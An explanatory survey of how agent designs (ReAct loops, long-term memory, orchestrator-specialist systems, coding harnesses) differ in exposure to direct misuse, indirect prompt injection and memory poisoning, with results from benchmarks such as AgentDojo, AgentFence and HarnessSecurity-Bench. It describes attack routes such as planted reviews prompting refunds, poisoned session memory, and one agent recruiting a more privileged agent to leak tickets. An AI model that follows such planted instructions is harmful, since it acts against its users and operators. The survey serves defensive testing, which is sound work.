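# Comparing the Security Vulnerabilities of Different AI Agent Architectures

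## Agent architectures and the attacks made on them

In an AI agent, software repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, paying an invoice or writing to another agent. This ability to act makes agents useful, but it also gives attackers more to gain, because a manipulated agent can send messages or money as well as produce bad text. An agent's design affects where an attacker can get in and what the attacker can achieve. Comparing the security of architectures means measuring how often attacks succeed against different designs under the same conditions.

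### How software turns a model into an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To do something like open a mailbox, it needs the software around it, called the harness (some papers say scaffold or framework). In an engineering post, the AI company Anthropic defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Testers also use an "evaluation harness", which is separate software that sets the tasks and grades the outcomes and is not part of the agent.

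An architecture is the design of the control loop, the tool connections, the memory and the division of work among agents. A harness is the working code that implements an architecture. A configuration is one model in one harness with fixed settings. Every test measures a configuration, even if the published ranking lists only model names.

A widely copied control loop comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, whose title joins "reasoning" and "acting". At step t the model works from a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is the sequence of observations and actions so far. ReAct lets the model add free text to this sequence as well. Such a "thought" changes the context for later steps but has no effect on the outside world. An action does have an effect, and the world returns a new observation. Suppose a user asks an email agent to find the date of Maria's workshop and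 put it in the calendar:

| Cycle | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria probably sent the date by email | Search the inbox for messages from Maria | The mail tool returns three messages, the newest headed "Workshop" |
| 2 | The newest message fits the request | Open that message | The text gives 14 May at 10:00 |
| 3 | The calendar still lacks the event | Create an event for 14 May at 10:00 | The calendar tool confirms the new event |
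| 4 | Nothing remains to do | Report back to the user | The run ends |

The harness passes the context to the model, runs the action the model names, appends the result to the context, and repeats the cycle. The security problem begins in cycle 2, when text that the user did not write joins the user's request in the context. Every later choice depends on the whole context.

### What changes from one design to another

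In a plan-and-execute design, the model writes the whole plan before it acts, for example: find Maria's latest message, read the date, create the event. The agent reads the email only after the plan is written, so a stray instruction in it is less likely to add a step. It can still corrupt an existing step, for instance by giving a false date. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about agents that keep planning separate from tool results, noting that an injection that aims only to alter the result of one tool call would still succeed.

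The way an agent connects to its tools can vary independently of its control loop. In the original ReAct style, the model writes its chosen action as text and the harness parses it. With function calling, the developer gives the model a description of each function, and the model returns a structured call with the function's name and arguments. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools that separate servers run. A harness can fetch tool descriptions over MCP and pass them to the model through function calling, so agents often use both. With MCP, the tool descriptions can come from whoever runs each server instead of the agent's developer. The mail provider might run one server and an unknown developer another, and the model reads the descriptions from both.

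*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) separates an agent's short-term memory, which tracks the current task, from its long-term memory, which keeps rules, facts and records of past behaviour across sessions. An email agent with long-term memory might note that Maria's workshops always take place in Room 4, and use the note next month without opening the original message. The harness commonly retrieves memories by similarity, comparing the new request with stored entries and putting the closest few into the context.

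In an orchestrator-specialist system, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among specialist agents. A mail specialist reads Maria's message and reports the date, and the orchestrator passes the date to a calendar specialist, which never sees the message. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) also describes pipelines, in which each agent's output feeds the next, groups of peers without a permanent controller, and systems whose connections change during the work. The pattern of which agents can send messages to which others is called the topology. According to the survey, a hierarchical topology makes it possible to enforce rules centrally and give agents separate permissions, but an attacker who compromises the orchestrator can influence several agents below it.

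These features can be combined, so treating them as exclusive types muddles comparisons. The mail specialist may itself run a ReAct loop, call its tools through MCP and share a long-term memory with the calendar specialist. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) groups the designs in 85 papers into seven categories, including single-agent, multi-agent, tool-augmented and retrieval-augmented systems. The categories are useful for sorting papers, but one deployed system can belong to four of them at once. The question "Is ReAct safer than multi-agent?" has no clear answer because many multi-agent systems are several ReAct loops exchanging messages. A tester can ask a narrower question, such as what happens to a ReAct loop when a second agent joins it and the tools stay the same.

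### Three kinds of attack

In direct misuse, the user is the attacker and asks the agent to do something harmful. A mild example is a user telling an email agent to sign a colleague up for two hundred newsletters. The safe response is to refuse. The main public test for direct misuse is AgentHarm. *StepGuard* (2026) describes it as a set of openly malicious multi-step tasks, in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, that measures whether the agent refuses or carries on. The similar term "direct prompt injection" has a different meaning in some work. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), it means that an attacker adds an instruction to the prompt of a user with a legitimate task.

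In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for reviews of a dentist, where one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent books the appointment and fails if it only shows the review to the user. The attack exploits a basic weakness of language models, which, as Debenedetti and colleagues put it, operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

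Memory poisoning plants content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later work. For example, a web page could lead a shopping agent to record that its user loves purple wrapping paper, and a month later the agent would order every birthday present wrapped in purple. Zhang and colleagues formalise the attack as adding a set of entries A to the database, D_poison = D_clean ∪ A, where each entry pairs a plausible request with a corrupted plan. The attacker in their model cannot look inside the database but uses an ordinary injection, and the agent saves the tainted record of that task in its own memory. Indirect injection can therefore lead to memory poisoning, but the two need separate measurement because an agent may store the bad entry and never retrieve it, or retrieve it and ignore it.

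### Attack success rate and vulnerability profile

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. If 10 of 50 attempts succeed, the ASR is 20%. The rate depends on which attempts are counted, so anyone quoting an ASR has to state which ones it covers. Zhan and colleagues report two versions because some models often produced output that the harness could not interpret. For one open model, Llama2-70B, only 45.1% of outputs were valid, and the ASR was 86.9% among valid outputs and 39.2% among all outputs.

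The numerator varies too. Baek and colleagues found studies using the same term for producing forbidden text, choosing a malicious tool, disclosing information and actually changing an outside system. These outcomes differ greatly in seriousness.

A low ASR can also come from capability failures, which are runs in which the attack fails only because the agent is unable to perform the action. Zhang and colleagues found the lowest average ASR, 19.01%, in Mixtral-8x7B, which completed none of the ordinary tasks without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection had worked.

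Averages hide a further difference. A vulnerability profile is the set of ASRs of one configuration, listed by type of attack instead of averaged. Here are two invented agents:

| | Direct misuse | Indirect prompt injection | Memory poisoning | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Agent B | 60% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A and B are equally safe on average, but B is the better choice for a company whose trusted staff use an agent with long-lived memory, while A is better for a public service that wipes its agent's memory after each session. The averages also depend on the mix of attacks. If half of the attempts were direct misuse and a quarter were of each of the other two types, A would average 25% and B 37.5%.

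Models with similar average attack success rates (ASRs) can differ widely on individual attacks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma2-27B and GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost identical average ASRs, 54.34% and 54.16%. Under indirect prompt injection, the rate was 14.20% for Gemma2-27B and 55.10% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under a backdoor attack, which plants corrupted example plans in the agent's standing instructions, it was 54.50% for Gemma2-27B and 8.25% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. More recently, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on two attack surfaces, with identical rules for judging success, to study whether comparisons between models stay stable from one surface to the other.

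### Origins, and what the first benchmarks compared

Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, which interleaves reasoning and action, in October 2022 to improve performance, and did not evaluate its security. They tested it on Wikipedia questions, fact checking, a text game and a simulated web shop. With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, it beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in the game and 10 in the shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed such gains to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks rather than to the interleaving. By then the ReAct loop was widely used, and three benchmarks for attacks on agents appeared in 2024: InjecAgent in March, AgentDojo in June and Agent Security Bench in October. The models they tested are long out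 of date, but the benchmarks shaped later practice. AgentDojo remains in use, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has over 900 combinations of user task and attack, up from 629 in the original paper.

All three papers compared "agents" but mostly varied the model. InjecAgent came closest to comparing designs. It pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, making 1,054 cases, which Zhan and colleagues ran on 30 agents. Of these, 28 used different models with a ReAct prompt, and the other two used function calling. Only GPT-4 was tested both ways with the same model version, and its attack success rate (ASR) was 23.6% with the ReAct prompt and 6.6% with function calling. The GPT-3.5 comparison used two different versions of the model, so it cannot isolate the effect of the design. The test also starts midway through a run,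 with the user's tool call already made and the poisoned result in the context, so it reveals little about the agent's own planning.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested agents on whole tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and Slack environments. Their main comparison covers ten models as tool-calling agents. One of them, Llama 3 70B, had no built-in function calling and was given a special prompt instead, so the harness changed slightly along with the model. Their closest test of architecture compares defences for a single model, GPT-4o. In one defence, which borrows part of the plan-first idea, the model chooses the tools it will need before it sees any untrusted data. This lowered the ASR to 7.5%. The team noted that the defence is limited, because in 17% of the test cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

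Agent Security Bench covers the widest range of attacks but has the least variety in agent design. Its ten "agents" are job roles, such as system administrator or e-commerce manager, and Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that follows the ReAct framework throughout. Their results compare 13 models. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that vulnerability profiles differ between models, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they differ between architectures.

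Later work has only partly filled the gap. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies that had released code, data or other materials, and found that 16 tested only single agents, as did ten of the 11 benchmarks they reviewed. They caution that these counts apply to the work they selected, not to the whole field.

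## Mapping where an attacker can reach each architecture

An agent without long-term memory is not vulnerable to memory poisoning, and an agent that works alone receives no messages from other agents that an attacker could corrupt. Testers therefore work out which attacks each design allows before measuring how often attacks succeed. They usually do this by mapping the agent's trust boundaries, which are the points where text from an untrusted source can change a plan, a memory, a tool call or a message to another agent.

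### How to list the trust boundaries

The list starts with every source of text the agent reads and who can write to it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) classifies an email agent's tools this way. It treats the tools that fetch contacts and drafts as trusted because the mail program manages that data itself, and those that read emails and attachments as untrusted because outsiders can write the contents. These labels need care because a draft can quote an outsider's email. They can also change during a run. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) divides the sources at each time step t into authenticated and unauthenticated sets, S = S_auth,t ∪ S_unauth,t, and a user who logs out becomes an unauthenticated source.

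The tester then traces each untrusted source to the operations it can influence. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) treats a boundary as a place where untrusted data meets a privileged operation, and assigns each boundary a yes/no question. For text about to enter the prompt or memory, the question is whether it is safe to place among trusted instructions, and for an argument about to reach a program that will execute it, whether it is safe to run. The tester can look in the harness for the code that checks this at each boundary, and mark the boundary as open if there is none.

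Each attack also has preconditions, which the survey *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists by entry point. An attack through a tool typically needs a tool with loosely specified inputs, an attack on memory needs a memory that the agent can write to, and an attack across agents needs an open message channel with weak authentication. An attacker who can only chat with the agent also reaches different boundaries from one who controls a web page it will read or supplies one of its plugins.

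According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the attack surface grows with the product of the additions to a design rather than their sum. For example, three untrusted sources that can each influence the plan and the tool calls give at most 3 × 2 = 6 paths. Adding long-term memory raises the maximum to 4 × 3 = 12, because memory is both a third target and, since the agent reads it later, a fourth source. The true number is usually lower because a harness rarely connects every source to every target. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) points out that an attack can also cross several boundaries in a row, so the map should show whole routes as well as entry points.

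Published lists help testers avoid missing places an attacker could reach. OWASP's *Agentic Threats Navigator* (2025), a guide from a software-security organisation, covers reasoning, memory, tools, identity, human oversight and interaction between agents, while the benchmark HarnessRisk sorts attacks by six phases of an agent's lifecycle. But no list or map can show how often attacks through an open route succeed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked several commercial and open-source agents through different channels in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. Instructions planted in tools and in "skills" (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of task) succeeded more often than those planted in the agent's surroundings, such as emails.

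### One support agent, built three ways

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions from internal documents and can file returns or cancel orders. It rates the risk of injection through those documents as low, as long as they contain no product reviews, and treats the customer's own prompt as the main danger. If the retailer let the agent read reviews and gave it a refund tool, anyone who can post a review could feed text to an agent that can issue refunds.

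In the simplest build, a single ReAct loop reads the reviews and calls the tools, so a planted review can change the agent's next step or the details of a tool call. In July 2025 the security firm Noma Security reported a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a commercial platform for building agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), attackers could have used indirect prompt injection to extract customer records from companies that had enabled a feature for collecting sales enquiries through web forms.

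The next build adds long-term memory by having the agent save a summary of each chat. Text from a review can now enter a summary and influence a later chat in which nobody opens the review. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, demonstrated this route on an Amazon Bedrock agent by using a web page to plant instructions in the session summary, which persisted across sessions. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) calls such stored text an implicit control signal because it affects which tools the agent chooses later. If the retailer keeps one memory for all customers, a single malicious customer can use it to reach the rest.

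The last build starts from the version without long-term memory and splits the work among three agents. A product specialist reads the reviews, an orders specialist has the refund tool, and an orchestrator passes messages between them. The agent that reads a planted review can no longer issue a refund, so the attack has to pass through the orchestrator to the orders specialist.

| Attack | ReAct with tools | The same with memory | Orchestrator with specialists |
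|---|---|---|---|
| A customer requests a refund on someone else's order | Possible | Possible | Possible, through the orchestrator |
| A planted review makes the agent that reads it issue a refund | Possible | Possible | Not definable, as that agent has no refund tool |
| A planted review leads a different agent to issue a refund | Not definable | Not definable | Possible |
| A planted review affects a later chat in which nobody opens it | Not definable | Possible | Not definable |
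| One customer's chat changes the answers another customer gets | Not definable | Possible if customers share a memory | Not definable |

Dividing work among agents helps only if they cannot regain the removed access by messaging each other. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that help-desk agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist could regain it. A user with few permissions put instructions in a support ticket. When an administrator had a ticket-reading agent process it, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into the one the user could read. The agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so a map should record whose authority each agent uses as well as who wrote the text. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended the agents to work this way, and in November 2025 The Hacker News quoted Costello calling the outcome "expected behavior" under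 certain default settings.

A setting can also change how an attacker reaches the agents, even when the agents and tools stay the same. In Amazon Bedrock, a developer can send every request through a supervisor, or let a router pass simple requests straight to a specialist. In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, the researchers needed a different method to reach the specialists in each mode. In supervisor mode, they got a specialist to create a fraudulent refund ticket. They ran these tests with Bedrock's prompt-attack guardrail off, and turning it on stopped the attacks.

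### When an attack does not apply

The "not definable" cells make averages misleading. Suppose that direct misuse succeeds in 20% of attempts and indirect injection in 40%, both with and without memory. Memory poisoning is not definable for the build without memory, so that build averages 30%. If memory poisoning succeeds in 6% of attempts against the build with memory, that build averages (20 + 40 + 6) / 3 = 22%, which is lower even though it has every weakness of the simpler build plus a new one.

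Scoring the missing attack as 0% would make the simpler build average 20%. That puts the two builds in the right order here, but it also counts the simpler build as having resisted an attack that nobody could have attempted. A more informative report compares the builds on the attacks they share, where both average 30%, and lists the 6% separately as a risk that memory adds. Comparing only the shared attacks would leave out the risks that a new component brings.

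An empty cell can also mean that nobody has run the test. Baek and colleagues list the architectures that researchers have tested against each type of attack, and warn that an attack may still work on architectures not listed for it. A results table therefore needs separate marks for "not definable", "not tested" and "tested without success".

### AgentFence: 14 attack classes on eight agents

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, February 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare architectures across a full set of boundaries. It tested eight agent types on one fixed model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so that differences in results would come from the software around the model. The tasks were 91 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Each agent made a short plan, identified sources, answered, cited its evidence and then dealt with follow-up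 questions. The attacks built up over several turns of the same conversation, without a reset.

The attacker in these tests could influence only what an agent normally reads: user prompts, retrieved content, tool outputs, shared memory and messages from other agents. A run counted as a security break if the log showed at least one of five violations:

- The agent used a forbidden tool or exceeded its budget.
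- It gave a permitted tool an unsafe argument, such as a file path outside its allowed area.
- It treated a source without authority as if it had authority, or acted under the wrong identity.
- It stored a forbidden instruction or changed its objective without authorisation.
- It gave a wrong answer or cited conflicting evidence, and the log linked the error to the attack.

The last rule requires a link, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count. Software labelled the clear cases, and two reviewers independently judged the ambiguous ones. Their agreement on a 20% sample was high (Cohen's κ = 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A break rate is broader than an attack success rate because it counts a stored instruction even if the attacker never gains anything from it.

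Puppala and colleagues also labelled every pairing of agent and attack class. "Exposed" means at least 30% of runs ended in a break under standard settings, with 30 or more runs per pairing. "Partly exposed" covers lower rates, breaks only under looser settings, and attacks on components that are off by default. A cross means the attack does not apply. The table below gives their mean break rates, standard deviations, and label counts.

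| Agent | Mean break rate | Classes labelled exposed | Classes with a cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 7 | 1 |
| CrewAI | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 6 | 0 |
| BabyAGI | 0.45 ± 0.08 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenDevin | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 6 | 1 |
| Deep-Researcher | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 10 | 1 |
| Open-Researcher | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 9 | 1 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| LangGraph | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 2 | 0 |

The attack classes differed more than the agents did. The paper gives mean rates for eight of the 14:

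| Attack class | Agents labelled exposed (of 8) | Mean break rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 8 | Below 0.20 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 4 | Below 0.20 |
| State injection | 2 | Not given |
| Tool-use hijack | 4 | Not given |
| Planning manipulation | 2 | 0.44 |
| Retrieval poisoning | 4 | 0.47 |
| Web search result poisoning | 4 | Not given |
| Role confusion between agents | 5 | Not given |
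| Delegation attacks | 3 | 0.18 |
| Code-execution abuse | 2 | 0.22 |
| Leakage of the agent's reasoning | 2 | Not given |
| Objective hijacking | 2 | Not given |
| Denial-of-wallet (running up costs) | 3 | 0.62 |
| Authorisation confusion | 1 | 0.54 |

Looser settings, such as more retries or wider tool access, raised the rate for code-execution abuse from 0.22 to 0.49 and for delegation attacks from 0.18 to 0.46. The rates for retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation changed by less than 0.10, which suggests that tighter budgets and permissions would do little against those two attacks.

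To find causes, the team disabled single features in two unnamed agents. Removing persistent memory reduced breaks from retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation by "up to 35%". Removing retries reduced denial-of-wallet "significantly", but the paper gives no figure. The team also disabled delegation but reports no result. These experiments are the most useful in the study for comparing architectures because they change one feature at a time, but they are also reported in the least detail.

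### Where the AgentFence figures conflict

The rates and the exposure labels for direct prompt injection cannot all be right. All eight agents are labeled "exposed," which requires a rate of at least 0.30, but Puppala and colleagues put the average of the eight rates below 0.20.

The reported average of 0.54 for authorisation confusion is too high. Only CrewAI is labelled "exposed", so even if it broke in every run and the other seven agents stayed just under the 0.30 threshold, the average could reach only (1 + 7 × 0.30) / 8 ≈ 0.39. The same calculation limits denial-of-wallet to about 0.56, but the paper gives 0.62 in one place and 0.58 in another. Averaging over fewer agents could explain these figures, but the paper mentions no exclusions, and this would not explain the figure for direct injection.

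The ranking of agents has similar problems. BabyAGI is labeled "exposed" in three of 14 attack classes, which caps its mean score at (3 + 11 × 0.30) / 14 = 0.45. To reach its reported score of 0.45, the attacks in those three classes would have to succeed almost every time and the other 11 just under 30% of the time.

Each agent's mean covers only the attack classes that apply to it, so the means cover different sets of attacks. Going by the crosses alone, five agents are averaged over 13 classes and three over 14. The paper defines a cross both as an attack that cannot apply and as one that the agent "largely" mitigates. If AutoGPT's cross for leaked reasoning means successful mitigation, that class should count in its mean as zero or close to it. Counting it as zero lowers AutoGPT's mean from 0.51 to 0.47, and CrewAI replaces AutoGPT as the most vulnerable agent. LangGraph has the lowest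 mean either way.

The robustness checks do not settle these doubts. Puppala and colleagues varied the 30% threshold from 20% to 40% and found the same order of agents, but the threshold affects only the labels, not the means. They also repeated some tests on another model and found the same relative differences, but they did not name the model or give its results. They standardised prompts, tools and budgets where they could, but kept each framework's own tool access, retries and delegation. The gap of 0.22 between AutoGPT and LangGraph therefore reflects the combined effect of each framework's features.

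The version that Puppala and colleagues published in the AAAI Summer Symposium Series proceedings in 2026 corrects none of this. It repeats the exposure labels, the mean rates and the statement that direct injection stays below 0.20, and they still promise to release the code and configurations "upon acceptance". Without a break rate for each agent and attack class, outsiders cannot tell whether the labels or the averages are wrong. Testers can reuse the attack classes and the rules for counting breaks, but the ranking is too unreliable to guide a choice between frameworks.

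## Setting up a fair comparison

The agents in the AgentFence tests differed in several features at once. A tester can avoid this by deciding before the first attack which condition will change and which will stay the same. The right choice depends on the question, so a buyer choosing between two products needs a different test from an engineer who wants to know whether long-term memory makes an agent easier to attack.

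### What to hold fixed

Suppose the furniture retailer wants to compare the ReAct and orchestrator builds of its support agent. Any condition in this table could change the ASR for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

| Condition | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider updates the model between tests, and only the second build gets the new version |
| Tasks | One build gets more questions about reviews, so it reads more planted text |
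| Tools | Only one build can issue refunds, so the other is safe from refund fraud whatever its design |
| Permissions | One build asks for approval before a refund, and the other pays at once |
| Step and cost limits | One build runs out of steps before it reaches the planted review |
| Attack budget | The attacker gets one attempt at one build and fifty at the other |
| Judge | One judge counts an attempted refund as a success, the other only a completed one |

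Limits are the hardest to match because an orchestrator and two specialists may need several model calls for work that a single ReAct loop does in one. Giving every agent the same limit allows the team more calls in total, but giving both builds the same total may stop the team before it finishes. Capping the total is usually fairer, provided the tester reports how much each build used and how many runs hit the cap.

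Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a carefully controlled comparison in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They tested six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, on 23 programming tasks with one model, GLM-5.2. They ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, each time starting a recorded version of the harness in a fresh container with an eight-hour limit. Software outside the agent's reach then checked for attack effects, such as a change to a protected file or a planted secret reaching the attacker's server. Their ASR is the share of these checks that found an attack effect, so a single run can count several times. Separate checks covered the user's own task and showed when a harness was safe only because it had stopped working.

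Readers can judge such controls only if the tester publishes them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "harness card" that lists the tools, context handling, retry rules, output checks, permissions and other settings behind a score.

### Default or equalised settings

Many people will use a product with its default settings, but these vary a great deal between products. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses and confirmed 205 implementations, 109 of which are off by default. Using the same settings for every product removes these differences, which makes it easier to trace a result to the design.

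Auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking for confirmation, can outweigh everything else in the comparison. When Zhu and colleagues switched it on, the ASR across the six harnesses rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. A test that left it on in one harness and off in another would mostly measure the effect of auto-approve.

Approval prompts are hard to test because an automated run has nobody to answer them. Zhu and colleagues used a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, as the reviewer, so their 29.2% partly measures how careful that reviewer was. *HarnessSafe* (2026) avoids the problem by running each harness under the most permissive unattended profile it supports. This treats the products alike, but that profile may allow more in one product than in another, and we can infer little from the results about users who keep approval on.

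Test and production settings can produce very different results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments that measured how readily an agent compromises systems outside its assigned scope. This tendency could be more than 100 times lower under the production harness and system prompt than under OpenAI's research baseline.

A buyer should therefore start by testing the products with their default settings, and an engineer with equalised settings. Running both tests is better if the budget allows. If one product is safer by default but the gap disappears under equalised settings, the settings caused the gap, and users of the other product may be able to close it by changing theirs.

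### Whole harnesses or one component at a time

Comparing whole harnesses shows which product did better but not which part was responsible. The result may also depend on the attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports tests of the same model in Claude Code and Copilot CLI, using identical copies of a code repository with malicious setup instructions. Claude Code did better on one attack because it pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to refuse a command it has identified as suspicious. On a close variant, Copilot CLI did better because its standing instructions emphasize security more. The pause explained only part of the first result, since the model still refused in about a third of runs without the pause.

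Switching one component on and off gives clearer evidence about causes. Zhu and colleagues did this within each harness, keeping the other security settings fixed. Blocking network access cut the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the share of passed checks on the user's task fell by 24.5 percentage points. Blocking a list of dangerous commands lowered the attack success rate by 40.4 points and raised task performance by 5.2 points, partly because some attacks had spoiled the user's work.

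A single setting can do more than its name suggests. Marking a project as untrusted lowered the average attack success rate across five harnesses from 75.3% to 40.3%. However, one of the five, Gemini CLI, refused to start in all 40 of its untrusted runs. Without it, the average fell only from 75.8% to 50.4%.

Testing components one at a time can also miss a safeguard that has a backup. If the retailer's agent has both a refund limit and an approval step, it may block a large fraudulent refund until both are removed. A tester who suspects such an overlap needs to remove the two parts separately and together.

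### One model or a grid

Testing every architecture with one model is cheap and isolates the architecture, but the result may hold only for that model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, ran eight open-weight models in three agent frameworks with the same tasks and judge. Their score combines safe outcomes, recognition of the attack and success at the user's task, and higher is better. The framework averages were almost equal, at 51.8 for OpenClaw, 50.4 for Hermes and 52.3 for NanoClaw. Two of the models show what those averages conceal:

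| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0 | 43.8 | −15.2 |
| GLM-5 | 62.3 | 71.7 | +9.4 |

Testing only with DeepSeek would have led to the conclusion that Hermes is much worse than OpenClaw, and testing only with GLM-5 to the opposite. Li and colleagues traced part of DeepSeek's drop to Hermes's stricter tool-permission interface, which made DeepSeek's exploratory tool calls fail early and left more runs incomplete. Some of the 15 points may therefore reflect unfinished work instead of successful attacks.

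The smallest design that can reveal such a reversal is a 2 × 2 grid of two models and two harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend it as a minimum, with the task order, environment, scoring script, model parameters and stopping rules held constant. A full grid allows the tester to divide the variation in the score B(M, H) of model M in harness H into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(mean over H) + Var_H(mean over M) + interaction

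The model effect is the difference between models averaged over harnesses, the harness effect is the difference between harnesses averaged over models, and the interaction is whatever depends on the particular pairing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models with three harnesses on ordinary coding tasks, without attacks. By this formula, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variation in their scores and the model for 3%. The AgentCanary results are almost the reverse, with 85% of the variation due to the model, 1% to the framework, and 14% to the pairing and chance.

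The choice of what to compare explains much of this contrast. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with similar coding scores and built harnesses ranging from minimal to elaborate, whereas Li and colleagues used strong and weak models in three ready-made frameworks. Neither percentage applies to agents in general. The interaction between model and architecture matters more for choosing an architecture because it shows whether the better design stays better when the model changes. But small reversals can be noise. In the coding grid, the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, and three of those six depended on a gap of half a point, or one run in 200.

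A grid is also the only way to separate the model's effect from the harness's when products come with different models. In *HarnessSafe*, Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-Sol had an attack success rate of 3.96%, and Hermes Agent with Kimi K3 had 10.81%. These figures do not show which harness is safer, because the models also differ and Hermes could not run some of the 328 cases. The paper's second experiment varies only the model, inside Claude Code.

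Testing every architecture with every model and attack quickly becomes expensive. With four architectures, four models, 50 attacks and ten repetitions, it takes 8,000 runs. A practical compromise is to test all the architectures with one model, then repeat the closest or most important comparisons with a second model from another developer.

### Tuning the attacks to each design

A fixed set of attacks favours designs it wasn't written for. Suppose a tester writes 50 injections that tell a ReAct agent to take an extra step, and 20 of them work. Against a plan-and-execute agent, whose plan is already fixed, perhaps only two work, so the success rates are 40% and 4%. An attacker who knew about the plan would instead falsify the data that a planned step uses, such as the account number for a refund. If 15 of 50 such attacks worked, the fair comparison would be 40% against 30%.

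Testers distinguish static attacks, which they write in advance, from adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's behavior. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that leading models have saturated the static benchmarks since fall 2025, meaning that the old attacks rarely succeed. A test cannot rank designs if the attack success rate is near zero for all of them.

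Adaptation can also change the ranking. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports the share of 1,024 web tasks on which an attack succeeded, first with the original injection and then with up to 64 attempts adapted to each target. Four of its seven targets were:

| Target model | Original injection | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
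| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

GPT-5.5 looked safest against the original injections, but after attackers adapted them, its attack success rate was more than twice that of Sonnet 5. Part of the rise comes from giving the attacker 64 attempts instead of one. But repetition affects every target, and real attackers can often try again.

Li and colleagues found a similar split under direct misuse. With fixed prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus both had unsafe outcomes in 28.3% of tasks. When the attacker revised the prompts using the agent's responses, the rate rose to 54.3% for Qwen3.6-Plus and fell to 19.6% for Opus 4.6. Adaptive attacks are therefore not always stronger, perhaps because repeated attempts make some models more cautious.

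Tests of defences show the same risk. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a filter called PIGuard blocked every static attack on an agent using the old model GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of tuned ones. Of five defences that had nearly stopped the static attacks, only Progent also held against the tuned ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that static attacks rarely beat. These rates are not directly comparable, because the static attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 chosen for being vulnerable.

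*PromptArmor* (2025) is a counterexample. It describes separate attack searches against an agent with and without a defence, and the defence kept attack success rates low against both sets of attacks. This is a good design, but it used only one search method, and a stronger one might have found more attacks that work.

These studies varied models or defences, not whole architectures, so no one has yet measured how much tuning would change the ranking of architectures. It would probably have some effect, because each architecture, like each defence, blocks some attack routes and leaves others open.

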